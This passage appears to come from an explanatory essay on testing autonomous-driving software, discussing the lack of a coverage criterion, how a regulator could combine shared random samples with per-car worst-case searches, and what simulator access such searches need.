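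Joseph Sifakis, who co-wrote *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, complained in October 2026 that there is no coverage criterion for driving, meaning a rule for deciding how much of the possible traffic a set of tests has covered. Ordinary software has simple versions, such as the share of program lines that the tests have run. Without a criterion for driving, someone who writes a fixed catalogue can't show that the list is long enough, and a tester who searches a range can't show that the search went on long enough. This is a problem for both kinds of catalogue, and most of all for treating a pass in either as proof of safety.

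A regulator could combine shared and fitted tests, because they measure different things. It could fix the ranges and the definition of failure, then draw one random sample of cases and run every car on it, which would make the failure rates comparable. Drawing the sample after the makers submit their software would stop them from tuning to it. The regulator would then search the same ranges for each car's worst case, using the same algorithm and number of runs for every car.

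Suppose car A fails 12 of 600 sampled cut-ins, all at low speed, and car B fails none, so the sample favours B. If the search then finds a cut-in where B doesn't brake at all, it has found a fault that neither the sample nor a set of shared failures was likely to reveal. The regulator should require B's maker to fix the fault and then search again. It shouldn't add the case to the common list and expect A to fail it too.

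A regulator could also run the search if makers had to supply a version of their software that runs in a common simulator. E² only needed to run the policy and observe what it did. The surrogates of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive needed the weights of each planner's head, which a company may refuse to hand over.
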